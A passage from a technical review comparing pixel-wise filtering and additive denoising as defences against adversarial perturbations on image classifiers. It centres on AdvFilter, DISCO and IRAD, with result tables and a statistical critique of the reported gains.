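In the example, the centre pixel at the edge has the value 0.53. With σ_r = 0.1 and equal spatial weights, the filter gives neighbours on the same side of the edge a weight of 1 if their value is 0.53 and 0.84 if it is 0.47. It gives pixels across the edge a weight of 0.011 or less. The filtered value is 0.5015, so the filter has removed 95% of the perturbation and kept the edge.

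With σ_r = 0.01, even the 0.47 neighbours would get almost no weight, so the perturbation would remain. With σ_r = 1, the pixels across the edge would count nearly as much as the rest, and the edge would blur. Paris and colleagues report advice to set σ_r to about twice the local noise level, but a defender seldom knows how strong an attack will be. The weighting rule also compares only pixel values, so it treats faint real texture like a perturbation of equal contrast. When Tomasi and Manduchi filtered a photograph of onions, the outlines stayed crisp but the fine texture disappeared.

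The bilateral filter is a weak defence by itself. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, trained small CIFAR-10 classifiers with different pre-processors. Under a multi-step attack with a perturbation strength of 0.03, accuracy was 0.2% for the plain classifier and 1.0% for the one with a bilateral filter. Adding random Gaussian noise to the image instead gave 25.5%, adding noise and then filtering gave 36.5%, and filtering before adding noise gave 28.1%.

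Here the combination gained about 36 percentage points, more than the 26 from adding the two separate gains. Stalder and colleagues explain this geometrically. A filter pulls a perturbed image back towards natural images, which fails if wrongly classified images lie very close to the clean one. Noise moves the image in a random direction, which helps when the region of wrongly classified images is thin. The combination's accuracy was only 18.9% under an attack that averages over the random noise, compared with 12.0% for noise alone.

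### Predicting a kernel for every pixel

A neural network can replace the bilateral filter's rule. Mildenhall, Barron and colleagues (2017), in *Burst Denoising with Kernel Prediction Networks*, built one to clean up bursts of noisy photographs from a handheld camera. For a burst of M frames, the network predicts a K × K kernel for every pixel of every frame. It filters each frame with that frame's kernels and averages the results:

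$$\hat I_p = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{q \in N(p)} w_{m,p,q}\, X_{m,q}$$

where X is the value of pixel q in frame m, and w is its weight in the kernel for pixel p. With K = 5 and M = 8, the network outputs 200 weights per pixel. Like HGD's denoiser, it has a contracting and an expanding half with connections between them.

The network computes the weights from a large part of the image but applies them only to a small neighbourhood. It can therefore detect an edge from its wider surroundings instead of from the difference between two noisy values. An earlier kernel predictor, designed for computer-generated scenes, required all the weights to be positive and sum to 1. Mildenhall and colleagues dropped this restriction because it made training unstable. Without it, the weights can be negative, so a kernel can sharpen as well as smooth.

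To test whether the kernels helped, they modified the network to output pixel values directly and gave it three extra layers. At the three noise levels within the training range, kernel prediction gave a PSNR of 36.5, 33.9 and 31.2 dB, compared with 35.9, 33.4 and 30.7 dB for direct prediction. At a higher noise level than any in training, both methods gave 28.0 dB. The direct network tended to smooth away detail. This is evidence that filtering works better than predicting pixel values directly, but they did not test a network that adds a correction to the image.

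Much of the benefit came from the burst, since the camera's noise differs from one frame to the next. A defender usually has only one image. With a single frame, the kernel predictor's PSNR fell from 36.5 to 35.0 dB at the lowest noise level. BM3D, a well-known denoiser that averages similar patches within one image, scored 33.9 dB. The single-frame predictor also scored higher than BM3D at all the other noise levels.

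The network also received an estimate of the noise level. A version without this input was almost as good within the training range but reached only 22.4 dB at the highest noise level, which suggests that predicted kernels can depend heavily on the noise they were trained on.

Large kernels take a lot of computation because the number of weights per pixel grows with K². *Basis Prediction Networks for Effective Burst Denoising with Large Kernels* (2019) reduces the number of values to predict by using one small set of basis kernels for the whole image. Each pixel then needs only a few coefficients to combine the basis kernels into its own.

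### Adding and filtering with the same network

According to Huang and colleagues, AdvFilter was the first method to use kernel prediction against adversarial images. To test whether it was better than adding a correction, they trained both kinds of denoiser using the same network, a U-Net with eight blocks of three convolutional layers. The first five blocks reduce the image to a 14 × 14 grid with 512 features at each position, and the last three expand it again.

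Only the final output layer differs. The additive denoiser's layer produces three numbers per pixel, one correction for each colour channel. The filter's layer produces 3K² numbers per pixel, a K × K kernel for each channel, which would be 75 numbers if K were 5.

They trained each denoiser once with the image-level loss and once with the semantic-level loss, making four denoisers for each classifier and dataset. For the photographs, they took 5,000 ImageNet images, five from each class, and attacked each one at twelve strengths from 0.0001 to 0.5. This gave them a training set of 60,000 pairs of attacked and clean images.

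Huang and colleagues tested every denoiser on 1,000 images at each attack strength, using the 40-step transfer attack described earlier, which is computed on the undefended classifier. The images came from the NeurIPS-2017 photographs, CIFAR-10, and SVHN, a dataset of small colour photographs of house numbers. The table gives the accuracy at selected strengths.

| Classifier and dataset | ε | No defence | Adding, image-level loss | Filtering, image-level loss | Adding, semantic-level loss | Filtering, semantic-level loss |
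|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, NeurIPS-2017 DEV | 0 (clean) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 92.8% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| | 0.0005 | 60.5% | 62.5% | 74.7% | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| | 0.001 | 26.8% | 29.5% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 54.9% |
| | 0.003 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| | 0.3 | 0% | 0.5% | 27.8% | 0.1% | 16.1% |
| VGG16, NeurIPS-2017 DEV | 0 (clean) | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
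| | 0.001 | 25.4% | 25.4% | 43.9% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0 (clean) | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| | 0.005 | 34.5% | 34.5% | 69.9% | 34.9% | 66.0% |
| | 0.01 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 43.7% | 7.6% | 42.3% |
| | 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 8.4% | 0% | 10.6% |
| ResNet50, SVHN | 0 (clean) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| | 0.01 | 33.8% | 34.5% | 55.3% | 51.1% | 86.9% |
| | 0.03 | 4.0% | 4.1% | 14.9% | 20.0% | 75.6% |

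On the photographs, the size of filtering's advantage depends on the loss. For ResNet50 at a strength of 0.001, filtering leads by 18.9 percentage points with the image-level loss, but by only 1.7 points with the semantic-level loss, a net difference of 17 images in 1,000. VGG16 shows the same pattern, with leads of 18.5 and 3.1 points. (In their text, Huang and colleagues give 0.003 as the strength that reduces ResNet50 to 26.8%, but their table has 0.001.)

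Huang and colleagues' filter, trained with an image-level loss to match pixels, nearly doubles ResNet50's accuracy at 0.001, from 26.8% to 48.4%. Liao and colleagues' additive denoiser had given the classifier almost no help when trained with the same goal. Training with the image-level loss does not require sending gradients through the classifier, although Huang and colleagues still used the classifier to generate the attacks.

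On CIFAR-10, filtering beats additive denoising by about 35 percentage points at an attack strength of 0.01 with either loss. The two additive denoisers stayed within a point of the undefended classifier at every strength, so this lead amounts to the filter's gain over no defence, and the additive networks may have failed to learn. However, filtering lowers clean accuracy on this dataset by one or two points, and at the weakest attack strengths the classifier does better without it.

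SVHN provides the best evidence for filtering. With the semantic-level loss, the additive denoiser raised accuracy at 0.03 from 4.0% to 20.0%, while filtering raised it to 75.6% and also had higher clean accuracy.

Filtering does better than adding at most attack strengths, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it has "absolute advantages". On the photographs, however, neither method gives much protection beyond the weakest attacks. At a strength of 0.003, less than one grey level, all four ResNet50 denoisers leave accuracy below 9%. The image-level filter does better against much stronger attacks, with 27.8% accuracy at a strength of 0.3, which they attribute to the mixture of strengths in its training set.

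### How close the filtered images are to the originals

Huang and colleagues also report that filtering gives better image quality. For ResNet50 on the photographs, the average PSNR was:

| ε | Adding, image-level loss | Filtering, image-level loss | Adding, semantic-level loss | Filtering, semantic-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 31.8 dB | 32.4 dB | 30.1 dB | 29.9 dB |
| 0.01 | 31.4 dB | 32.1 dB | 29.9 dB | 29.7 dB |
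| 0.03 | 29.9 dB | 31.6 dB | 28.6 dB | 28.8 dB |
| 0.1 | 24.4 dB | 28.3 dB | 23.0 dB | 26.3 dB |
| 0.3 | 16.5 dB | 22.0 dB | 14.3 dB | 22.5 dB |

They describe filtering as better at most of the thirteen strengths with both losses. With the image-level loss, it is better at every strength. With the semantic-level loss, the additive denoiser has the higher PSNR on clean images and at every strength up to 0.01, though by less than 0.3 dB, and filtering leads only from 0.03 upwards. Their second measure is structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark. On this measure too, filtering is clearly better only at high strengths.

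For weak attacks, all four denoisers move the image further from the original than the attacker did. Even at an attack strength of 0.01, the attacked image has a PSNR of at least 40 dB, while the best denoiser's output has about 32 dB. In that range, comparing PSNR shows which denoiser disturbs the image least, but small differences are a poor guide to accuracy. At 0.001, the image-level filter has the highest PSNR, but the classifier labels more images correctly after either denoiser with the semantic-level loss.

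### Local prediction and resampling

Later defences still rebuilt each pixel from its surroundings but computed the new value differently. *DISCO* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022) replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network. An encoder first computes 64 features for every pixel. The small network then takes the features in the 3 × 3 neighbourhood around a pixel and outputs that pixel's colour. Each feature draws on a wider area, so the colour depends on more than those nine pixels.

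DISCO argues that it should be enough for a defence to learn what small patches of an image normally look like, because the attacker leaves the overall structure alone. Modelling patches takes fewer parameters and less data than modelling whole images. DISCO has 1.6 million parameters and trains on 50,000 pairs of attacked and clean images with an image-level loss.

Ho and Vasconcelos tested DISCO on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack at 8/255, with the attack computed on an undefended WideResNet. DISCO raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 85.6%, with 89.3% accuracy on clean images. An autoencoder that redraws the whole image reached 67.4% on attacked images and 76.5% on clean ones. A DISCO trained on ImageNet with single-step attacks still reached 74.3% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which supports the view that DISCO learns more about patches than about particular objects.

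Huang and colleagues' filters had reached only 8% to 11% on CIFAR-10 at almost the same strength, also under a transfer attack. But the classifiers, attacks and training data differed. DISCO was trained only on attacks at 8/255, the strength used in the test, whereas the filters were trained on twelve strengths. The gap therefore can't show that a learned function is better than a weighted sum.

Cao and colleagues approached the problem through resampling, which treats the image as a continuous surface and reads off new pixels at slightly different positions. If R is the continuous version of the image, the new pixel at position (i, j) is

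$$\hat I[i,j] = R(i + u_{ij},\; j + v_{ij})$$

where u and v are the shifts for that pixel. The simplest continuous version is bilinear interpolation, which computes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. A shift of half a pixel in both directions gives each of them a weight of 1/4, and on the checkerboard the two raised and two lowered pixels cancel exactly. Bilinear resampling is therefore a kind of pixel-wise filtering in which two numbers determine the whole kernel.

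Their simplest experiment separates the effect of averaging pixels from that of moving them. They shifted every position by 1.5 pixels in both directions, which places the new pixels halfway between the old ones. With bilinear interpolation, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 42.3%. When each new pixel instead copied the nearest old one, which moves the image without averaging, accuracy was 0.9%. Averaging therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain, but it lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points. Random shifts, different for each pixel, gave 30.2% accuracy under attack with bilinear interpolation and lowered clean accuracy to 53.8%.

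IRAD, their full method, replaces bilinear interpolation with a network similar to DISCO's and adds a second network, SampleNet, that predicts the shift for each pixel. Without shifts, IRAD's accuracy was 84.6% under the same attack and 89.7% on clean images. SampleNet raised these to 89.7% and 91.7%, while a fixed shift of 1.5 pixels lowered them to 47.6% and 53.5%. Predicting the shifts evidently helps, but most of the protection comes from the network that recomputes the colours.

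That network needs attacked images in training, because computing each pixel from its neighbourhood gives no protection unless the network learns what to remove. When Cao and colleagues trained it to reproduce clean images, increase their resolution or fill in missing parts, accuracy under attack was never above 0.2%. Accuracy was 24.4% when they trained it to remove Gaussian noise, and 76.7% when they trained it on perturbations from projected gradient descent.

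Neither the DISCO paper nor the IRAD paper includes an additive denoiser such as HGD in its main comparisons, so they do not test filtering against additive denoising. Cao and colleagues included NRP, the purifier that generates a new image, and it reached only 3.8% accuracy under the transfer attack. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under attacks of strength 8/255 that take increasing account of the defence.

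| Pre-processor | Clean | AutoAttack on the classifier alone | BPDA | AutoAttack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median filter | 79.7% | 42.5% | 25.1% | – |
| NRP | 92.9% | 3.8% | 0.3% | – |
| DISCO | 89.3% | 85.6% | 22.6% | 0% |
| IRAD | 91.7% | 89.7% | 74.3% | 0% |

Under BPDA, which replaces the pre-processor's gradient with an approximation, DISCO falls below the plain median filter. Ho and Vasconcelos got better results under BPDA with a different classifier, and reached 57.8% by applying DISCO five times in a row. IRAD appears much stronger at 74.3%. But running AutoAttack on the whole system reduces both DISCO and IRAD to 0%, so BPDA must have failed to find perturbations that defeat IRAD.

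Cao and colleagues then placed a shortened version of DiffPure in front of IRAD. DiffPure adds random noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, here in 20 steps instead of the usual 100. When AutoAttack was run on the whole system, accuracy was 8.0% with DiffPure alone and 74.1% with IRAD added. IRAD may help a great deal in this combination, but the attacker has to find gradients through a long random process, and AutoAttack's fixed settings may not be enough to do that.

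## Whether the filtering operation itself explains the advantage

Huang and colleagues trained pixel-wise filters and additive denoisers using the same U-Net and training images, and the filters usually did better. They attribute this to the filtering operation, but each kind of denoiser can produce almost any image that the other can, so the difference must come mostly from what the networks learned in training. How far the result applies beyond this experiment depends on whether the additive denoisers learned properly, how many images were tested, and whether the attacks would work in practice.

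### The same output from either form

Suppose a pixel of the attacked image has the value v, and an additive denoiser would add r to it. A filter gets the same result by giving the centre pixel a weight of 1 + r/v and the neighbours no weight:

$$\left(1 + \frac{r}{v}\right) v = v + r$$

For example, a weight of 0.943 lowers a pixel from 0.53 to 0.5. The division r/v is undefined for a black pixel, where v is 0, but the filter can instead give a neighbour of value u a weight of r/u. This fails only if every pixel in the neighbourhood is black.

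An additive denoiser can copy a filter by outputting the difference that the filter would make:

$$D(I^*)_p = \sum_{q \in N(p)} w_{p,q}\, I^*_q \;-\; I^*_p$$

A filter is harder for an additive network to reproduce when its weights vary across the image. The filter multiplies weights by pixel values directly, while the additive network has to approximate the multiplication with its ordinary layers, so a network of limited size may copy some filters imperfectly. A fixed blur is easier because the difference between the blurred and original images is itself a weighted sum of pixel values with fixed weights.

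### Kernels that can only average

The argument assumes that the weights can take any value. Many kernel predictors restrict them, usually with a softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs z into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$w_{p,q} = \frac{e^{z_{p,q}}}{\sum_{s \in N(p)} e^{z_{p,s}}}$$

If a kernel only takes weighted averages, each filtered pixel lies between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. *Procedural Kernel Networks* (2021) describes this as a guarantee against invented colours and brightness levels. It also limits the defence, because such a kernel cannot undo a uniform shift in a flat patch, whereas an additive denoiser can subtract it. These filters can therefore produce only some of the images that additive denoisers can.

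If the weights must sum to 1 but may be negative, the filter's output is again nearly unrestricted. With a weight of a on the centre pixel, whose value is v, and 1 − a on a neighbour of value u, the output is v + (1 − a)(u − v), which can take any value if u differs from v. In a nearly flat patch, though, even a modest correction needs very large weights.

A restriction can still help a network learn. *IDF* (2025), a method for removing kinds of noise absent from training, makes each kernel's weights sum to 1. According to the paper, this prevents shifts in brightness and colour under unfamiliar noise, and makes the network less able to memorise the noise it was trained on. *Basis Prediction Networks for Effective Burst Denoising with Large Kernels* also requires positive weights that sum to 1.

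Researchers disagree about how the softmax affects training. Mildenhall and colleagues found that it made the gradients unstable, while *Real-time Monte Carlo Denoising with Weight Sharing Kernel Prediction Network* (2022) says that it kept them stable. Both may be right, since the two networks had different designs and denoised different kinds of images.

Huang and colleagues do not mention a softmax or any other restriction on the filter weights, and their formula takes the weights directly from the network's last layer. They also cite the unrestricted network of Mildenhall and colleagues as an example of kernel prediction. Four of them earlier worked on *EfficientDeRain* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same formula to remove rain from photographs and states no restriction. AdvFilter's weights are therefore probably unrestricted. If so, its filters can make nearly any correction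 that an additive denoiser can.

### What each form makes easy to learn

A filter network that predicted the same blurring kernel for every pixel, regardless of the image, would still remove part of many perturbations, whereas an additive network that predicted the same correction for every pixel could only shift the colour of the whole image. Filtering therefore gives the network a useful starting point, although a well-trained additive network could reach the same result.

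Work on ordinary denoising supports the idea that kernels are easier to learn. *Procedural Kernel Networks* reports that kernel predictors train much faster than networks that predict pixels, and *Denoising with Kernel Prediction and Asymmetric Loss Functions* analyses their convergence rates mathematically to explain why they perform better. But both papers compare predicting kernels with predicting the finished colours. An additive denoiser starts from the attacked image, so it should gain less from switching to kernels.

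Networks that predict filter kernels don't always outperform even those that predict pixel colours directly. Mildenhall and colleagues tested both kinds on Gaussian noise, which neither had encountered in training. The table gives the results in PSNR for versions with and without an estimate of the noise level.

| PSNR of the noisy image | Kernels, with estimate | Finished colours, with estimate | Kernels, no estimate | Finished colours, no estimate |
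|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 dB | 34.0 dB | 33.7 dB | 33.3 dB | 33.7 dB |
| 20 dB | 31.3 dB | 30.9 dB | 25.4 dB | 28.5 dB |
| 15 dB | 28.1 dB | 28.1 dB | 15.9 dB | 20.8 dB |
| 10 dB | 23.9 dB | 25.4 dB | 10.1 dB | 15.0 dB |

Without the estimate, the kernel network performed worse at every level and barely changed the noisiest images. AdvFilter's filters receive only the attacked image, so they also lack this estimate.

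The case for filtering is also weaker for adversarial images than for rain. *Uncertainty-Aware Cascaded Dilation Filtering for High-Efficiency Deraining* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2022) states the method's assumption that a clean pixel is a linear combination of its neighbours. Rain leaves some pixels clear, and the paper's network learned to give those pixels more weight. Projected gradient descent can change every pixel, so the filter may have no clean neighbours to use and would then depend on their perturbations cancelling out.

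### Additive denoisers that changed almost nothing

With the image-level loss, several of the additive denoisers in AdvFilter's comparison gave almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was the same with and without the denoiser at all thirteen attack strengths, including zero. For VGG16 on the photographs, it was the same at every strength except zero (clean images), where it differed by one image in 1,000. The undefended classifier scored 0% on CIFAR-10 at the five highest strengths, so the matches there mean little. The matches at the other eight strengths are more informative, because accuracy ranged from 7.5% to 92.7%.

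The most likely explanation is that these networks learned to output a correction close to zero. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove this, because a denoiser can alter an image without changing its label. Huang and colleagues' additive denoiser for ResNet50 visibly altered clean photographs, with an output PSNR of only 31.8 dB, yet accuracy never rose by more than 2.7 percentage points. However, ResNet50's accuracy did change slightly at most of the strengths below 0.01. A denoiser that noticeably altered CIFAR-10 images would be unlikely to leave all eight accuracies exactly the same. The PSNR of its outputs would settle the question, but Huang and colleagues report PSNR only for ResNet50 on the photographs.

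The image-level loss may push a network towards a correction of zero. The loss sums absolute errors, and the guess that minimises the expected absolute error is the median. If the network can't tell whether the attacker raised or lowered a pixel, and both are equally likely, the median correction is zero. A filter can still lower the same loss by averaging.

The design of the U-Net may have made the signs harder to learn. Huang and colleagues describe connections to the last three blocks only from the second, third and fourth blocks. In a typical U-Net, only the first block works at full resolution. If theirs does the same, no connection carries full-resolution features to the output, so the network has to build its corrections from coarser ones. This is difficult because a perturbation can change sign from one pixel to the next. Kernels are easier to predict from coarse features, because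 neighbouring pixels can often share similar kernels and the filter applies them to the full-resolution image. Liao and colleagues' U-Net, which has full-resolution connections and was trained with the same kind of loss, removed more than half of the pixel error from strongly attacked photographs.

The comparison is fair in that both denoisers had the same network, data and training procedure, and it shows that this procedure worked better for filters. But on CIFAR-10, and for VGG16 with the image-level loss, the additive denoiser provided almost no defence, so these results are weak evidence of how a filter would compare with an additive denoiser that had learned its task. On VGG16 at a strength of 0.001, the filter scored 43.9% and the additive denoiser 25.4%. An additive network that output the same corrections as the filter would also have scored 43.9%.

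A fixed blur would have been a useful third method to compare. Cao and colleagues' fixed averaging gave 42.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked at a strength of 0.031, compared with 8.4% for AdvFilter's image-level filter at 0.03. Because the classifiers and attacks differed, these figures don't show whether the fixed weights were better or how much the predicted kernels added to plain averaging.

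In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the additive denoiser did better than the filter. They trained both with the image-level loss and placed each in front of an adversarially trained SVHN classifier. Under a transfer attack of strength 0.3, accuracy was 77.7% with the additive denoiser and 57.0% with the filter. So filtering isn't always better, even with the same network and training procedure.

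### How large a gap could be chance

If the true accuracy is p and the test has n images (here 1,000 at each strength), the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two such accuracies measured on separate samples would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

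For ResNet50 on the photographs at 0.001, filtering leads by 18.9 points with the image-level loss. That lead is nearly nine standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. With the semantic-level loss, filtering leads by 1.7 points for ResNet50, which is less than one standard error, and by 3.1 points for VGG16, which is about 1.4 standard errors.

These calculations treat the samples as separate, but both denoisers cleaned the same images. The comparison therefore depends on how many images the classifier labelled correctly after only one of the two denoisers. The filter's lead of 1.7 points means that 17 more of these images were labelled correctly after the filter than after the other denoiser. If there were only about 20 such images, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but with more than about 70, the lead would be within two standard errors. Huang and colleagues do not report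 the number, so the lead alone is not enough to judge whether chance explains it.

With the semantic-level loss, the ResNet50 filter is ahead or level at every strength, which hints at a small real advantage. But all these results come from the same two trained networks, and Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs. Retraining the networks from different random starting weights would probably change the accuracies slightly, so a lead of one or two points could come from a lucky training run, regardless of the number of test images.

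### Perturbations that rounding removes

Several of the attacks in the comparison are weaker than half a grey level, or about 0.00196, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would remove them. At a strength of 0.001, the attacker can raise a pixel from 100 to at most 100.255, and rounding returns it to 100. Rounding restores the image exactly only if the original pixel values were whole numbers, and resizing before the attack can produce fractional ones.

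Where rounding works, it beats all four denoisers. At 0.001, it would restore ResNet50's accuracy on the photographs to 91.3%, while the best denoiser reaches 54.9%. The table shows filtering's lead over additive denoising, in percentage points, on either side of the threshold.

| ε | Grey levels | Photographs, image-level loss | Photographs, semantic-level loss | CIFAR-10, image-level loss | CIFAR-10, semantic-level loss | SVHN, image-level loss | SVHN, semantic-level loss |
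|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 18.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 35.4 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 20.8 | 35.8 |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 55.6 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 10.8 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 40.8 |

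All the rows are for ResNet50. On the photographs, for perturbations that aren't clearly visible, filtering's lead is largest at a strength of 0.001, where rounding would make both denoisers unnecessary. The lead is at most about three points from 0.003 to 0.03, which covers most of the strengths attackers would realistically use. It grows again for very strong attacks, reaching 27.3 points at 0.3 with the image-level loss, but people can easily see perturbations of that size.

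On the small images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, filtering still leads when perturbations are too strong for rounding to remove. On CIFAR-10, the additive denoisers it beat did almost nothing. But on SVHN with the semantic-level loss, the additive denoiser did learn something useful, and the filter leads by 55.6 points at a strength of 0.03. Sampling error and rounding can't explain that lead, so it is the strongest evidence that filters are easier to train, though it comes from a single dataset and a single training procedure.

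### What image quality says about robustness

Huang and colleagues also count the filters' higher PSNR as an advantage. To compare PSNR with attack strength, it helps to convert it back to a typical error per pixel value, the square root of the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = 10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$$

The image-level filter had the best PSNR on clean photographs, 32.4 dB, which corresponds to an error of about 0.024, or six grey levels. Seven of the twelve attack strengths tested are smaller than this error, so for those attacks the PSNR of the filter's output mostly measures the distortion that the filter itself adds.

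The perturbation therefore barely changes the PSNR. An attack at 0.001 lowered the filter's PSNR from 32.375 dB on clean images to 32.370 dB, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy on the filtered images from 92.8% to 48.4%. As Liao and colleagues had found, small errors left in an image can grow inside the classifier, and PSNR does not measure that growth.

Under weak attacks, a denoiser that did nothing would have a higher PSNR than any of the four denoisers. It would leave clean images unchanged and score at least 60 dB at an attack strength of 0.001, where the best of the four scores 32.4 dB, but accuracy would remain at the undefended 26.8%.

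A large change to the image can also leave the perturbation in place. A smooth shift in colour, for example, would lower the PSNR without disturbing the attacker's pixel-by-pixel pattern. Huang and colleagues' image-level additive denoiser altered clean photographs by about 0.026 per pixel value, 26 times the size of a 0.001 perturbation, but raised accuracy against that perturbation by less than three points.

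At 0.001, the order by PSNR is almost the reverse of the order by accuracy:

| Denoiser (ResNet50, photographs, ε = 0.001) | PSNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, image-level loss | 32.4 dB | 48.4% |
| Adding, image-level loss | 31.8 dB | 29.5% |
| Adding, semantic-level loss | 30.1 dB | 53.2% |
| Filtering, semantic-level loss | 29.9 dB | 54.9% |

This partly reflects the training losses, since only the image-level loss rewards matching the original pixels. When trained with that loss, the filter has higher PSNR and accuracy than additive denoising. With the semantic-level loss, its accuracy is still slightly higher, but its PSNR is lower.

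PSNR is more informative under strong attacks, where the perturbation is much larger than the denoiser's side effects. At an attack strength of 0.1, the image-level filter leaves a typical error of 0.038, compared with 0.060 for the additive denoiser, so the filter restores the picture better. Its accuracy is also higher, at 10.8% compared with 0%. But at 0.3, the filter's PSNR falls from 28.3 dB to 22.0 dB while its accuracy rises to 27.8%, so even under strong attacks, a picture closer to the original isn't always easier for the classifier to recognise.

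## How filtering depends on the perturbation strengths it was trained on

A defender doesn't know in advance how strong an attack will be, so Huang and colleagues trained their filters on attacks of twelve strengths, from 0.0001 to 0.5. On the photographs, the filter with the image-level loss worked against the weakest attacks and partly against one of the strongest, but failed almost completely in between. When they trained the same filter on strong perturbations only, it lost accuracy on clean images but did far better against attacks in the middle of the range.

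The table gives ResNet50's accuracy on the photographs under the same 40-step transfer attack as before.

| ε | No defence | Filter trained on all twelve strengths | Filter trained on strong perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 91.3% | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.0005 | 60.5% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| 0.001 | 26.8% | 48.4% | 75.8% |
| 0.003 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 69.4% |
| 0.005 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.4% | 52.5% |
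| 0.03 | 0% | 3.1% | 29.8% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 3.6% | 0% |

At a perturbation strength of 0.005, changing the training strengths raised accuracy by 62 percentage points. Switching from adding to filtering, with all twelve strengths in training, raised it by less than one point. The training strengths mattered much more here than the choice between the two methods. An additive denoiser might have improved as much, but Huang and colleagues did not train one on strong perturbations only.

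The failure in the middle of the range occurs only on the photographs, where it also occurs with VGG16. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, filters trained on all twelve strengths lose accuracy fairly steadily as the attack gets stronger. For example, with the semantic-level loss on SVHN, accuracy is 86.9% at a strength of 0.01, 50.2% at 0.1 and 20.8% at 0.3.

### Why the middle strengths are difficult

Huang and colleagues suspect that perturbation strengths are hard for the filter to distinguish. Weak and strong perturbations have very different patterns, so a network can easily learn suitable kernels for each. Medium perturbations resemble both weaker and stronger ones, which makes the right kernel harder to choose. They see the success of the filter trained on strong perturbations as support for this explanation.

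Their next experiment fits it less well. They gave one U-Net four output layers, called heads, each predicting its own kernels. The heads shared the rest of the network, but each learned only from attacks at three of the twelve strengths.

| Head and its training strengths | Clean | ε = 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.3% | 73.3% | 26.8% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
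| Head 1: 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0005 | 91.4% | 75.0% | 28.5% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Head 2: 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 | 91.4% | 75.2% | 28.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Head 3: 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 | 91.6% | 79.8% | 37.5% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Head 4: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 52.7% | 29.7% | 4.7% |

At nine of the twelve attack strengths, the best head had trained on stronger perturbations. Head 3 was best on clean images and at the two weakest strengths, and head 4 was best from 0.0005 to 0.3. At 0.5, all four scored 0%. Head 4 always scored within half a point of the separate filter trained on strong perturbations. Huang and colleagues don't list the strengths used to train that filter, but those were probably the same three as head 4's.

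Head 3 trained only on the middle strengths, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, and scored 0% at all three. It should have handled them well if the difficulty were telling the strengths apart.

Another possible explanation is the image-level loss. Suppose that smoothing a photograph removes most of a perturbation but introduces an average error of 0.02 (an invented figure) through lost detail. Against an attack at 0.003, leaving the image alone gives an error of at most 0.003, so the loss is lower without smoothing. Against an attack at 0.1, the error without smoothing can be five times the error from lost detail, so the loss is lower with smoothing. A head trained only on strong attacks would then learn to smooth every image, which also removes weak perturbations. The loss measures only the size of the error, even though a small leftover perturbation evidently harms classification more than the lost detail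 does.

The kernels that Huang and colleagues display are consistent with this. The example kernel hardly changes its pixel at a strength of 0.0001 but changes it a lot at 0.1. But the loss can't be the whole explanation, because the semantic-level loss takes account of the classifier and still only raised the twelve-strength filter's accuracy at 0.005 from 1.4% to 2.6%. The image-level filter also noticeably altered even clean photographs. Training separate filters on the middle strengths, one with each loss, would help to distinguish the explanations.

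### Blending two decoders

The full AdvFilter method is designed to combine the clean accuracy of one filter with the robustness of the other. It keeps the U-Net's encoder (the contracting half) and attaches two copies of the decoder (the expanding half). Each decoder predicts a kernel for every pixel and produces its own filtered image.

One decoder trains on all twelve strengths and the other only on 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Huang and colleagues name them after the attacks they handle best, calling the first "small & large" and the second "median". Names that describe the training, "all-strengths decoder" and "strong-attack decoder", are easier to follow.

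The method then has to decide which filtered image to trust at each pixel. For each decoder it takes the largest weight in the pixel's kernel:

$$U(p) = \max_{q,c} \; w_{p,q,c}$$

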